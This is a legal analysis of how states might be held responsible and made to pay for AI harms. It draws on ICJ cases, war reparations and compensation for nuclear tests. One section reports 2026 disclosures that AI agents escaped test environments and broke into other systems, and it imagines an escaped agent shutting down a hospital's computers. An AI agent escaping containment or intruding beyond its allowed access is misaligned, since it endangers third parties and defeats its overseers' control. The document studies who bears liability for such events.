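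States probably must find out about serious and foreseeable dangers from AI on their territory and take reasonable steps against them. A specific duty to prevent extinction, strict enough to make a government stop a project it wants, is still a proposal. A state can breach the more modest duty before any damage occurs, so another state could demand that it regulate AI before a catastrophe.

### Agents that left their test environments

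In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Both are private American companies, and nothing suggests that the US government directed the tests, so the intrusions are not attributable to it. The United States could be responsible only if it failed to exercise due diligence.

Suppose another company's agent escapes during a test in California and shuts down a hospital's computers in Lisbon. Portugal would first have to show that the duty applies to computer operations, which the United States has not accepted. It would also have to address the wording of *Corfu Channel*, which refers to acts contrary to the rights of other states. Private companies generally cannot violate those rights, because international law does not bind them. The usual answer is to ask whether the intrusion would have been unlawful if the state itself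 had done it. The harm would also have to be serious. Shutting down a hospital's computers surely qualifies, but looking around a foreign server and leaving probably would not.

Responsibility also depends on what the state knew. Before the disclosures, the US government could have argued that it knew only in general terms that agents might escape, and had no information about any particular test. That defence would have been respectable but imperfect, because *Pulp Mills* requires a state to monitor private operators, and a government that never asks cannot plead ignorance indefinitely. Boutin takes the same view of states that buy military AI without examining it: "Wilful blindness is not an excuse for non-compliance". The defence is much weaker after the disclosures, because the government now knows that this kind of accident happens and which companies run such tests.

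The state's duty depends on what is reasonable. It could require companies to test capable agents on isolated networks, report escapes within hours and let inspectors check. Its existing law against hacking is aimed at people who mean to break in, so it does little to stop an accident. Once officials learned that the agent was inside the hospital's network, they would also have to warn Portugal and make the company shut the agent down. The case against Albania rested mainly on its failure to warn the British ships.

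If the government did these things and the agent escaped anyway, the United States would have met its duty, and the hospital would have no claim through Portugal. If the government did nothing after the earlier disclosures, Portugal would have a good case. The home state is therefore usually not responsible for the first accident of a new kind, but later ones are harder to excuse.

### Force majeure and necessity

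A state that has breached an obligation may still have a defence. Article 23 excuses conduct that is due to force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. Greater difficulty or expense is not enough. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a weapon's mechanical malfunction as force majeure. If a missile's fin breaks in flight and the missile hits a village, the state that fired it is normally excused.

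She distinguishes that from a design failure, which the state may have had a duty to discover when it reviewed the weapon. Much of what people call malfunction in AI is closer to a design failure, because the hardware works but the model does something that its training made possible and nobody wanted. Force majeure also fails as a defence if the state helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. A government that fields a learning system knowing that nobody can fully predict its behaviour has arguably done both. The defence adds little where the state owes only due diligence, since reasonable care already satisfies that duty.

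Necessity, under Article 25, covers a state that deliberately breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The defence would probably fail for a government that claimed it had to deploy an unsafe system because a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Hungary pleaded ecological necessity after abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, but the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the dangers were too uncertain to be imminent and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. A state racing its rivals to deploy AI has likewise contributed to the situation it cites as its excuse. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach that seriously impairs an essential interest of the states to which the breaching state owes the obligation, and it normally does not excuse violations of the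 laws of war.

The threatened state may find the defence of necessity more useful. If a model were spreading from a foreign laboratory and the laboratory's government refused to act, a neighbour might hack into the laboratory to shut the model down and plead necessity. It could not plead necessity for bombing the data centre in breach of the ban on aggression, because the defence does not excuse breaches of the most fundamental rules. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still pay compensation for material loss.

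The International Law Commission may clear up some of the uncertainty about due diligence. In 2025 it added the topic to its programme of work and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as special rapporteur. Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a general duty or only a standard of care attached to particular obligations, such as protecting embassies or preventing pollution. If it is a general duty, a government must act against any serious danger that it knows its territory poses to other states, and this applies to AI without a special rule. If it is only a standard of care, the victim's government must first find an existing obligation that covers the harm, and there may not be one for an AI agent that damages data but not the environment. The Commission took more than four decades to complete the Articles, so states will probably have to deal with several generations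 of AI models before it finishes its work on due diligence.

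## How one state claims compensation from another

Suppose patients died when the American company's AI agent shut down the hospital's computers in Lisbon, and Portugal can show the United States had ignored earlier escapes. Portugal then has a sound claim, and Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility obliges the United States to make full reparation. But to be compensated, the Portuguese government must decide to bring the claim, and it needs a tribunal the United States has agreed to, proof of the damage the breach caused, and some way to collect.

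### The claim belongs to the government

The patients' families have no claim of their own under the general law of state responsibility. Their government can take up ("espouse") their case, a practice called diplomatic protection, but it then asserts its own right to have its nationals treated lawfully. It decides whether to claim, how much to ask for and when to give up, and it can trade the claim for something else. In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended that governments pass any compensation on to the injured people, but no general rule requires them to.

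A government can normally bring a claim only for its own nationals. If a Brazilian tourist died in the hospital, her family would depend on Brazil to bring the claim. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so a claim for damage to a Portuguese-owned firm registered in Dublin would belong to Ireland.

Victims must usually try the courts of the responsible state before their own state can claim on their behalf. They don't have to bring a suit that is bound to fail, so the immunities in American law make this requirement easier to satisfy. The Commission would also drop the requirement for victims who had no relevant connection with the responsible state before the injury, which describes most people harmed by a stray AI agent. The requirement does not apply to injury to the state itself, such as damage to a public hospital.

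The harder problem is political, because Portugal relies on the United States for its defence. Its ministers may decide that a quarrel with Washington would do the country more harm than the families have suffered.

### Finding a court

No international court has automatic power over every state. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a claim only if both states have consented. A state can consent to a single case, or it can consent in advance by declaring that it accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. Nicaragua relied on both kinds of advance consent when it sued Germany over arms supplies to Israel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*.

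*Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction to 75, well under half of the UN's members. The United States, China, France, Russia, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not among these states. A declaration works only against another state that has made one, so Portugal, which accepts the Court's jurisdiction, could not sue the United States this way.

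Britain, Germany, Japan, India and Canada accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but with reservations. Germany excludes disputes over deploying its armed forces abroad, and Britain narrowed its declaration after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament. Canada now requires at least six months' written notice before another state sues it. Because Canada can change its declaration with immediate effect, it could use those six months to exclude the dispute. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls the combined effect of Canada's reservations an effective withdrawal.

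The remaining option is a treaty clause that sends disputes to the Court, but such a clause covers only disputes about that treaty. This limits Iran, which has demanded reparations over the school in Minab. Iran could sue over the airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988 because both countries had joined civil aviation treaties with such clauses. It later brought other cases under a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending that treaty, and no other treaty gives Iran an obvious way to sue over a missile strike on a school. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI would not help a claimant either, because it leaves disputes to negotiation and other peaceful means that the parties choose.

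The outcome of a claim can depend more on whether the other state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction than on the facts. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued both Uganda and Rwanda over the war that began on its territory in 1998. Uganda had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, but Rwanda had not. The Court ordered Uganda to pay hundreds of millions of dollars and held that it had no jurisdiction over Rwanda, although the two countries' armies had fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani. According to Anderson (2026), in *ICJ*, Congo has now brought a third case against Rwanda after failing twice to get one heard.

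### The link between breach and loss

Congo's case against Uganda is the best modern guide to what a claimant must prove. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for invading Congo, occupying its Ituri district, killing and torturing civilians, and looting natural resources. It left the two governments to negotiate compensation. They could not agree, and Congo returned to the Court to ask for more than $11.3 billion.

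Under the ICJ's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), a state can recover only for losses whose link to the breach is "sufficiently direct and certain". Certainty concerns whether the breach caused the loss at all, and directness concerns how remote the loss is from the breach and how much else intervened. Congo argued that Uganda should pay for any loss that would not have happened without the invasion, regardless of intervening causes. The judges applied the stricter test but added that the required link can vary with the rule broken and the kind of injury.

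About $5.7 billion, half of Congo's claim, was for damage to its economy as a whole. The Court rejected that half entirely because Congo had not shown a direct and certain link between Uganda's conduct and the damage. Congo had also asked Uganda to pay 45% of some losses to which other armies and armed groups had contributed, a figure based on the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The Court found that this had no basis in law or fact.

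Suppose a government's AI agent disables the cranes at a foreign port. The cost of repairing the cranes is a direct loss, and the food that rots on the dock probably is too. A claim for a fall in national output that economists attribute to the port's closure would probably fail, as Congo's claim did. If agents from several countries together crashed a market, the claimant could not simply charge each country according to its share of the agents.

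A state that commits a wrong still owes compensation when other causes contributed to the loss. In some situations it must pay for the whole loss. Albania, for example, had to compensate Britain in full for the ships mined in the Corfu Channel, regardless of who had laid the mines. In other situations judges divide the loss, and the 2022 judgment gives little guidance on when to use each approach.

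Causation is hardest to prove when the breach is a failure to regulate. In Bosnia's genocide case, the Court refused compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted it. The United States could likewise argue that the agent would have reached the Lisbon hospital even if regulators had done their job. (Careless firms in Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's model escape liability with the same argument.) When Uganda made this argument, the judges replied that the Bosnian ruling concerned only the duty to prevent genocide and that Uganda, unlike Serbia, had been an occupying power. So it remains unclear what Portugal would have to prove.

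Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, would rely mainly on foreseeability. He argues that if a state deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, the tool's predictable failures are consequences of the deployment, even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning. An enemy who corrupts the tool's training data would not break the chain of causation, because engineers already know about such attacks. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might. This is a sensible answer to a government that says it could not have foreseen the harm, but it does not help a claimant who cannot show that the tool caused the damage.

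### When the respondent holds the logs

To show what an AI agent did, investigators would want its logs (records of the instructions it received and the commands it issued), the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the software around it. They could then try to replay the incident. In the Lisbon case, all of this evidence would be in California. Portugal would have the hospital's records, which might show what entered the network but not which model sent it or what safeguards the company had switched off.

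Even a replay may not prove that the model caused the shutdown, since a model can respond differently to the same input. If it issues the harmful command in 30 of 100 runs, that shows it could have caused the shutdown, but proving that it did requires other evidence.

The ICJ can ask a government for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot seize anything. It has been fairly lenient with governments that refuse. In the Corfu Channel case Britain, the claimant, withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. In the Bosnian case they declined to make Serbia hand over complete minutes of its defence council. In 2022 the Court repeated that it cannot presume that missing evidence would have supported the other side.

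Two other rules favour the claimant. The Court may relax the burden of proof when the respondent is better placed to establish a fact, and it allows inference when the claimant cannot obtain direct evidence, as it did for Britain in the Corfu Channel case. Because Uganda had occupied Ituri and had a duty to keep order there, the judges went further and required it to prove that a given injury in the district was *not* the result of its failures. The burden stayed on the claimant for injuries elsewhere in Congo.

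A victim state would want the Ituri rule applied to AI, and it has a fair argument when the laboratory belongs to the government, which controls the building, the servers and the records. But the rule came from the special duties of an occupying army. A court would more likely ask the government to explain what its laboratory had been doing, and draw inferences if the explanation was poor. It would have less reason to do even that if the records belonged to a private company.

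### $325 million for five years of war

Congo could not name most of its victims. Uganda argued that it should pay only for harm to specific people and property at specific places and times. The Court refused to require such detail in a case of mass injury. It accepted a lower standard of proof for the amount of damage than for responsibility, and awarded a "global sum" for each broad class of harm, within the range that the evidence suggested.

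The sums were $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, together less than 3% of what Congo had asked for. Congo had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, relying on surveys that compared wartime mortality with what it would otherwise have been. The judges estimated that Uganda's violations had killed between 10,000 and 15,000 people. If the whole $225 million had been for those deaths, it would have amounted to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death. The actual figure is lower because the sum also covers injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and displacement.

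The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* criticises the International Court of Justice for not revealing what value it put on a life or how many rape victims it counted, and questions whether the judgment meets the Court's duty to give reasons. It also reports that only one of the four experts the Court appointed helped the Court significantly. That expert estimated the value of looted resources, which is easier to value than harm to people.

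Global sums make it possible to compensate mass harm, which would be valuable after an AI disaster that slightly injured a million people. But judges who accept weaker evidence also reduce the award to account for the uncertainty. A state whose AI system does widespread, poorly recorded damage may therefore pay a smaller share of the true cost than a state whose missile hits a single building.

Uganda has paid most of the money. The ICJ (2022) ordered five yearly instalments of $65 million from 1 September 2022, with 6% interest on late payments. Congo's justice ministry said the country had received $260 million by September 2026 (allAfrica, *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée*, 2026). That equals four instalments. The fifth had fallen due a few days earlier and was apparently still outstanding.

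The victims have done less well. Justice Info's *FRIVAO*, named after the Congolese fund that distributes the money, reports that the justice ministry keeps about 23% of each instalment before passing on the rest. The fund paid $4 million for a zoo in Kisangani with assessed losses of about $768,000. Its former coordinator and a former justice minister are on trial, accused of embezzling more than $20 million. According to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026), the payments of $2,000 due to each individual victim have stopped, and auditors are checking a list of 14,800 people in Kisangani who supposedly received them. Uganda's payments may still deter Uganda, which loses the money whoever receives it, but they also show that victims may go uncompensated when their government owns the claim.

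### Nicaragua wins and gives up

The ICJ cannot enforce its own judgments. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it, and the Council may recommend or order measures. But any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto the resolution, including one aimed at itself. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore block the Council from enforcing any judgment against them.

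Nicaragua sought compensation from the United States at the International Court of Justice after the United States armed the contras and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours in the early 1980s. The United States had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American countries. The Court held that this came too late because of the promised notice period. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985 and withdrew its acceptance altogether that October.

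The judges continued without the United States. In June 1986 they held that it had used force unlawfully and had intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed reparation. Nicaragua had asked for an immediate first payment of $370.2 million, but the Court left the amount of reparation for a later stage.

Nicaragua then went to the Security Council. In October 1986 eleven members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar resolution by a large majority, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

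Nicaragua then submitted its estimate of the damage, and the United States did not respond. In February 1990 Violeta Chamorro, whom the United States had supported, won Nicaragua's election and took over a ruined economy that needed American aid. The United States pressed her government to drop the claim. In September 1991 Nicaragua told the Court that it was giving up all further rights in the case, and the Court removed the case from its list without setting the amount of compensation.

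The veto was only one reason Nicaragua was never paid. It had won on the law, but it needed American aid more than another judgment it could not enforce.

### Countermeasures

A state that cannot get a remedy from a court may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break its obligations to the wrongdoing state but are lawful when used to make that state comply. Portugal, for instance, might suspend a treaty that gives American companies a privilege.

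The Articles on State Responsibility limit countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must stop once the other state complies, and normally also if the wrong has ended and the dispute is before a court that can make binding orders. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if it blames the wrong government for a cyberattack, its retaliation is itself a breach.

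Countermeasures can work between rich countries. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying passengers on to Paris after it switched them to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States threatened to stop French flights to Los Angeles. Each country wanted access to the other's airline market. The two governments went to arbitration, and the tribunal held that the American threat was proportionate.

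Poor countries seldom have anything comparable. If Ghana suspended an aviation agreement because an American AI agent had disabled its ports, Ghanaian travellers would probably suffer more than the United States would. The same imbalance exists in trade law, which has its own rules on retaliation. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a World Trade Organization case over American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not lift the restrictions in response.

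A state's success in claiming compensation depends on its leverage, which does not always match its size. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and any government would take a threat to delay their delivery seriously. Few of the states likely to be harmed by an AI accident have that kind of leverage.

### Airliners and embassies

States sometimes pay without a judgment. The case closest to AI is that of Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner in the *Koohi* lawsuit. The Aegis system on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. This is public because the US Navy examined the ship's data tapes and published most of its findings, but a less open navy could have kept the tapes secret.

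The United States contested the ICJ's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996 before the court ruled. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. It expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability. The payment was part of a $131.8 million package that also settled unrelated banking disputes, so both governments had other reasons to sign.

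In a second case, in May 1999, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit an arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China was furious, and the United States needed its cooperation on trade and in the Security Council. Within the year, Washington had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. The mistake at Minab was similar and killed far more people, but Washington has made no comparable offer to Iran, which was at war with the United States.

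Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, wants to replace this kind of discretion with law. She argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause disasters, such as the downing of a passenger jet, for which no individual is criminally guilty because nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes holding the state liable for serious violations of the laws of war, as domestic tort law came to deal with industrial accidents. She also observes that states seem to have little interest in building effective international tort regimes, and the record since then supports her.

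### Iraq after defeat

Iraq paid far more than any of these. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the following February. In Resolution 687, the Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss the invasion had caused, including environmental damage, and Iraq accepted the resolution as a condition of the ceasefire. This settled Iraq's responsibility, so the UN Compensation Commission, which the Council set up in Geneva, only had to decide who had lost what.

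The United Nations Compensation Commission, set up after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion. To process them, it grouped similar claims, checked samples and used fixed amounts, such as $2,500 for a person who had been forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait. It dealt with individuals' claims before those of companies and governments. It awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. A body handling claims from a large AI accident would probably need similar methods.

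The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The Council at first set aside up to 30% of the revenue, then reduced the share to 25% and later to 5% and less. Iraq could not easily refuse because the UN had imposed sanctions and controlled the oil sales. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, more than thirty years after the invasion.

### Ukraine's claims and Russia's assets

Ukraine has tried to build a similar system without a Russian defeat or a Security Council resolution, which Russia would veto. In November 2022 the General Assembly recommended an international register of the damage, and the Council of Europe set one up the next year. The register had collected more than 80,000 claims by December 2025, when some 35 governments, along with the European Union, signed a treaty in The Hague to create a claims commission. The treaty takes effect only once it has 25 ratifications and the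 commission has enough money to start work. The commission will decide how much each claimant should receive, but it will have no power to make Russia pay.

An obvious source of compensation for Ukraine is the Russian central bank's frozen reserves. About €210 billion of them are in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The World Bank and its partners estimate that rebuilding Ukraine will cost more than $500 billion, so even all the frozen reserves would not cover it.

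Western governments have been willing to freeze these assets but reluctant to confiscate them. A central bank's property has strong immunity from seizure. A freeze can be defended as a countermeasure because, unlike confiscation, it is reversible. It is also unsettled whether states that Russia did not attack may take countermeasures on Ukraine's behalf. In December 2025 the European Union made its freeze indefinite. The same month, its leaders failed to agree on a loan to Ukraine backed by the assets, largely because Belgium feared being left with the legal risk. They decided instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine, which is to repay it only if Russia pays reparations.

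A peace agreement could still cancel the claims, because governments negotiating an end to a war can give up what individual victims are owed, as Nicaragua's government did. An American draft from November 2025 would have put $100 billion of the frozen money into US-led reconstruction projects and given the United States half the profits.

### Why some states paid

The strength of the legal case does not explain which states were paid. Nicaragua won a judgment but received nothing, whereas Iran was paid in a settlement before the Court had ruled on any of its claims.

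The claimant's side usually had something the payer wanted. Iraq, for example, wanted an end to sanctions. After the Corfu Channel judgment, Albania refused for four decades to pay the roughly £844,000 it owed. In 1992 it agreed to pay $2 million, and in return Britain let it have gold that the Nazis had looted and the Allies had held since the war. Uganda objected to the award Congo won against it but paid anyway. Its justice minister told Justice Info that Uganda valued relations with its neighbours. Congo is an important market for Ugandan exports, and Ugandan troops were fighting rebels there with Congolese consent.

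The size of the payment also mattered. The payments to Iran and China were trivial for the United States, and the victims were easy to identify from a passenger list or an embassy's staff. The judges in The Hague set Uganda's instalments at a level they thought it could afford. Only Iraq, which had just lost a war, paid tens of billions of dollars.

These few cases suggest, but cannot prove, how the United States or China would respond after an AI accident. Either might well pay for a single mistake with few victims if it needed the other government's goodwill. If the damage ran to hundreds of billions, no court that either state had accepted could order it to pay, and either could veto action by the Security Council. If payment becomes less likely as the harm grows, a powerful state begins to resemble Shavell's firm after all, because it can expect to pay very little more for an enormous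 accident than for a small one.

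## What nuclear-armed states paid for harm from weapons tests

Nuclear weapons tests offer the best record of what states pay when a technology they are racing to develop injures people. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested bombs in the open air, and the fallout reached other countries' citizens as well as their own. Treaties make the operators of civil nuclear plants liable for accidents, but no treaty does the same for weapons tests, so victims had to rely on lawsuits, diplomacy and special legislation.

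### The Lucky Dragon

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield of 15 megatons was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and far more than expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was fishing 160 km to the east, which the Japan Times' *Blast from the past* (2014) puts some 32 km outside the exclusion zone. Radioactive ash fell on the 23 crewmen for a few hours, and they soon became ill. The radio operator died that September.

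U.S. State Department records show that the American embassy in Tokyo first suggested a settlement of $150,000. Japan's Foreign Office replied that the damage came to slightly over $7 million. About $800,000 of that was direct damage, and the rest was lost profits, depressed prices and government spending. A tribunal might have rejected some of those losses as too remote, but none was involved, and the American ambassador considered the problem mainly political.

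Japanese officials privately thought the United States was legally liable. One of them told the embassy so in December but said his ministry did not want to press the issue, according to a U.S. State Department (1954) telegram. He asked the Americans to remove a phrase from their note that described the payment as an act of grace. An embassy officer replied that this was unlikely because the phrase was an essential point of the note. A senior official had explained that Washington wanted to be fair without setting "precedents which would be unfortunate".

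On 4 January 1955, ten months after the test, the United States offered Japan $2 million ex gratia, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan's cabinet set aside three quarters for the tuna industry. The boat's owner and crew shared $151,000, and the fishermen received an average of about $5,500 each. Japan got less than a third of its own estimate, but it was paid quickly because the United States wanted good relations with an ally whose public was furious.

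### The islanders' settlement

People in the Marshall Islands had no government of their own to negotiate for them. The United States administered the islands as a United Nations trust territory and carried out 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958. After the Castle Bravo test, it took two to three days to evacuate the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. It never evacuated Ailuk, although it knew that people there would receive more radiation than its own limits allowed, because it judged the effort too great for the risk (UN human rights office, OHCHR, *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment*, 2024). In May 1954 the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, and the United States exploded another bomb the following week. In 1964 Congress paid 82 people from Rongelap about $11,000 each.

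In the early 1980s about 5,000 islanders sued in the US Court of Claims. Some argued that the United States had taken their land without the compensation its constitution requires. That argument did not depend on the Federal Tort Claims Act, so the act's exceptions could not defeat it, and the judges refused to dismiss several of the claims.

The two governments then settled. In the Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986 and gave the Marshall Islands self-government, the United States promised to accept responsibility for compensation. A separate agreement under section 177 of the Compact set the amount at $150 million, paid into a fund, in "full settlement of all claims, past, present and future". The new Marshallese government espoused its citizens' claims and gave them up. The agreement also barred every US court from hearing such claims and protected American contractors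 as well as the US government.

The islanders argued that their government had no authority to settle for them. Two federal appeals courts held that the agreement barred their suits, including those under the FTCA, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (1988). In 1988 Congress voted $90 million for resettling Bikini, partly on condition that the Bikinians drop an appeal. The people of Bikini and Enewetak sued again in 2006, after the fund had proved too small. The Federal Circuit (2009) ruled against them because the two governments had "clearly and unambiguously agreed" to end the courts' power over the claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

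### What the tribunal awarded and what it paid

The agreement created a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshall Islands to divide part of the money. Its hardest problem was causation. In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests would cause about 530 cancers among some 14,000 exposed islanders, who would have had about 5,600 cancers anyway. Doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other, so a typical patient could not show that the tests had probably caused their cancer.

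The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal presumed causation. A claimant only had to prove that she had lived in the islands during the testing years and had a disease on the tribunal's list. This compensated many people whose illness the tests had not caused, but requiring each claimant to prove causation would have meant rejecting nearly everyone, including most of the people the tests had made ill.

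The presumption made claims easy to win, but the fund could not pay them in full. The negotiators had expected it to earn $18 million a year, a return of 12%, and to keep its original $150 million intact. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, the fund lost 15% of its value in 1987 and had earned about $160 million by 2001 instead of the expected $270 million. The tribunal paid awards in instalments as money became available. By the end of 2004 it had paid $71.7 million of the more than $87 million it had awarded for personal injuries, and over 40% of the recipients had died before receiving the full amount.

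Landowners did far worse. The tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563 million for the loss of their land, its cleanup and their hardship. Its property awards eventually totaled more than $2.2 billion, but Impunity Watch's *Nuclear Test Victims of Marshall Islands Denied Compensation for Third Consecutive Year* reports that it had paid only $3.9 million of them, or about 18 cents for every $100. The money ran out in 2009. The Congressional Research Service thought the tribunal had set some awards too high because it overestimated the rental value of the lost land. But even if every property award had been ten times too large, the landowners would have received less than 2% of the corrected amount.

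The islanders received more than the tribunal paid them. The fund also gave $182 million directly to the four most heavily exposed atolls, according to SpaceWar's *Marshalls nuclear compensation fund runs out of money*, and about $50 million to a health programme. The United States estimates that it has provided $850 million to the affected communities, including money from outside the fund. Marshallese officials object that much of the American spending paid for research on the effects of radiation.

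The agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask for more if new injuries came to light that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Its government made a request in 2000, relying partly on newly declassified records that suggested the fallout had spread further than the government had known. The State Department rejected the request in 2004, and Congress, which had no obligation to pay, never acted on it. New agreements that took effect in 2024 provide more money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023) reports that draft legislation included $700 million for a trust fund, which the chief Marshallese negotiator hoped to use for victims of the tests. But OHCHR notes that these agreements do not purport to provide reparations and leave the 1986 settlement unchanged.

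### Americans downwind of Nevada

The United States also tested bombs in Nevada, and the wind carried fallout over towns in Utah, Arizona and Nevada. In 1979, nearly 1,200 people from those towns ("downwinders") sued under the FTCA, blaming the tests for some 500 deaths and injuries. They sued after learning how much radiation they had received in the 1950s (Monson 1985, *Allen v. United States*).

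The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, heard 24 sample claims. In 1984 he found the government negligent in monitoring the fallout and in failing to warn residents how to protect themselves. He accepted that the decision to test bombs was a matter of policy, but did not accept that carelessness about public safety was one too. He entered judgment for nine plaintiffs and against fourteen, and left one claim undecided.

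The government appealed, and the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards in *Irene H. Allen v. United States* (1987). The court held that the discretionary function exception protected the safety programme as well as the tests, because Congress had let the Atomic Energy Commission decide how much monitoring and warning to provide. The plaintiffs could not point to any rule requiring a particular warning. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

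Congress compensated people who could not recover damages in court, as it had after Texas City. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 offered $50,000 to downwinders, up to $75,000 to people who had taken part in the tests and $100,000 to uranium miners. Downwinders qualified if they had lived in a listed county during the tests and developed a listed disease, without having to prove that the tests caused it.

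The programme expired in June 2024 when Congress did not renew it. In July 2025 Congress revived it until the end of 2027, raised the downwinders' payment to $100,000 and added people who had lived near waste from the wartime bomb project. By 24 August 2026 the programme had awarded over $3.3 billion on 51,994 claims since 1990, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. Downwinders account for about half of that. The eligibility test is now generous. Under the 2025 law, officials had approved 7,317 claims and denied five, with almost 36,000 still waiting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 07/17/2026* (2026).

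The Marshallese tribunal modelled its injury scheme on this Act, but its money came from a fixed fund, and the islanders had no vote in Congress. When the American programme ran short in 2001, Congress appropriated whatever the programme needed for the rest of the year.

### The French scheme

France carried out 17 tests in the Algerian Sahara from 1960 and 193 in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996. It had no general compensation law until 2010. That law presumed causation, but officials could reject a claim if they judged that the tests had added only a negligible risk. The Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026) reports that only 3% of 1,216 claims succeeded between 2010 and 2017.

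France's parliament removed the negligible-risk rule in 2017, and the share of claims that succeeded rose to about 44%. In 2019 it added a minimum dose requirement of one millisievert in a year, the usual safety limit for the public. By the end of 2025 France had paid €108 million on 1,538 claims, an average of about €70,000 each.

On 1 December 2026 the National Assembly gave final approval to a much broader law, which the government had tried to rewrite that day, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026). Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) reports that the law drops the dose threshold and reopens rejected claims but tightens some residence rules for Polynesia. Victims' relatives can now claim for their own losses, and France must reimburse Polynesia's health insurance fund for treating victims. The campaign group ICAN France, quoted in LABRATS's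 *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026), expects nearly 15,000 more people to qualify. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years, about twenty times what France paid in the first 15 years.

The table compares the main schemes. The delay runs from the first test that caused the harm to the settlement or law that provided the money, and many victims waited longer.

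| Harm | Legal route | Claimed or awarded | Paid | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Dragon crew and Japan's tuna industry | Diplomatic settlement, ex gratia | About $7 million estimated by Japan | $2 million | 10 months |
| Illness in the Marshall Islands | Settlement between governments, then a tribunal | About $91 million awarded | About $73 million | 40 years |
| Land in the Marshall Islands | The same | More than $2.2 billion awarded | $3.9 million on the awards, apart from the fund's direct payments to the atolls | 40 years |
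| Illness downwind of Nevada | Lawsuit lost on appeal, then a statute | $1.66 billion approved by July 2026 | Approximately the sum approved | 39 years |
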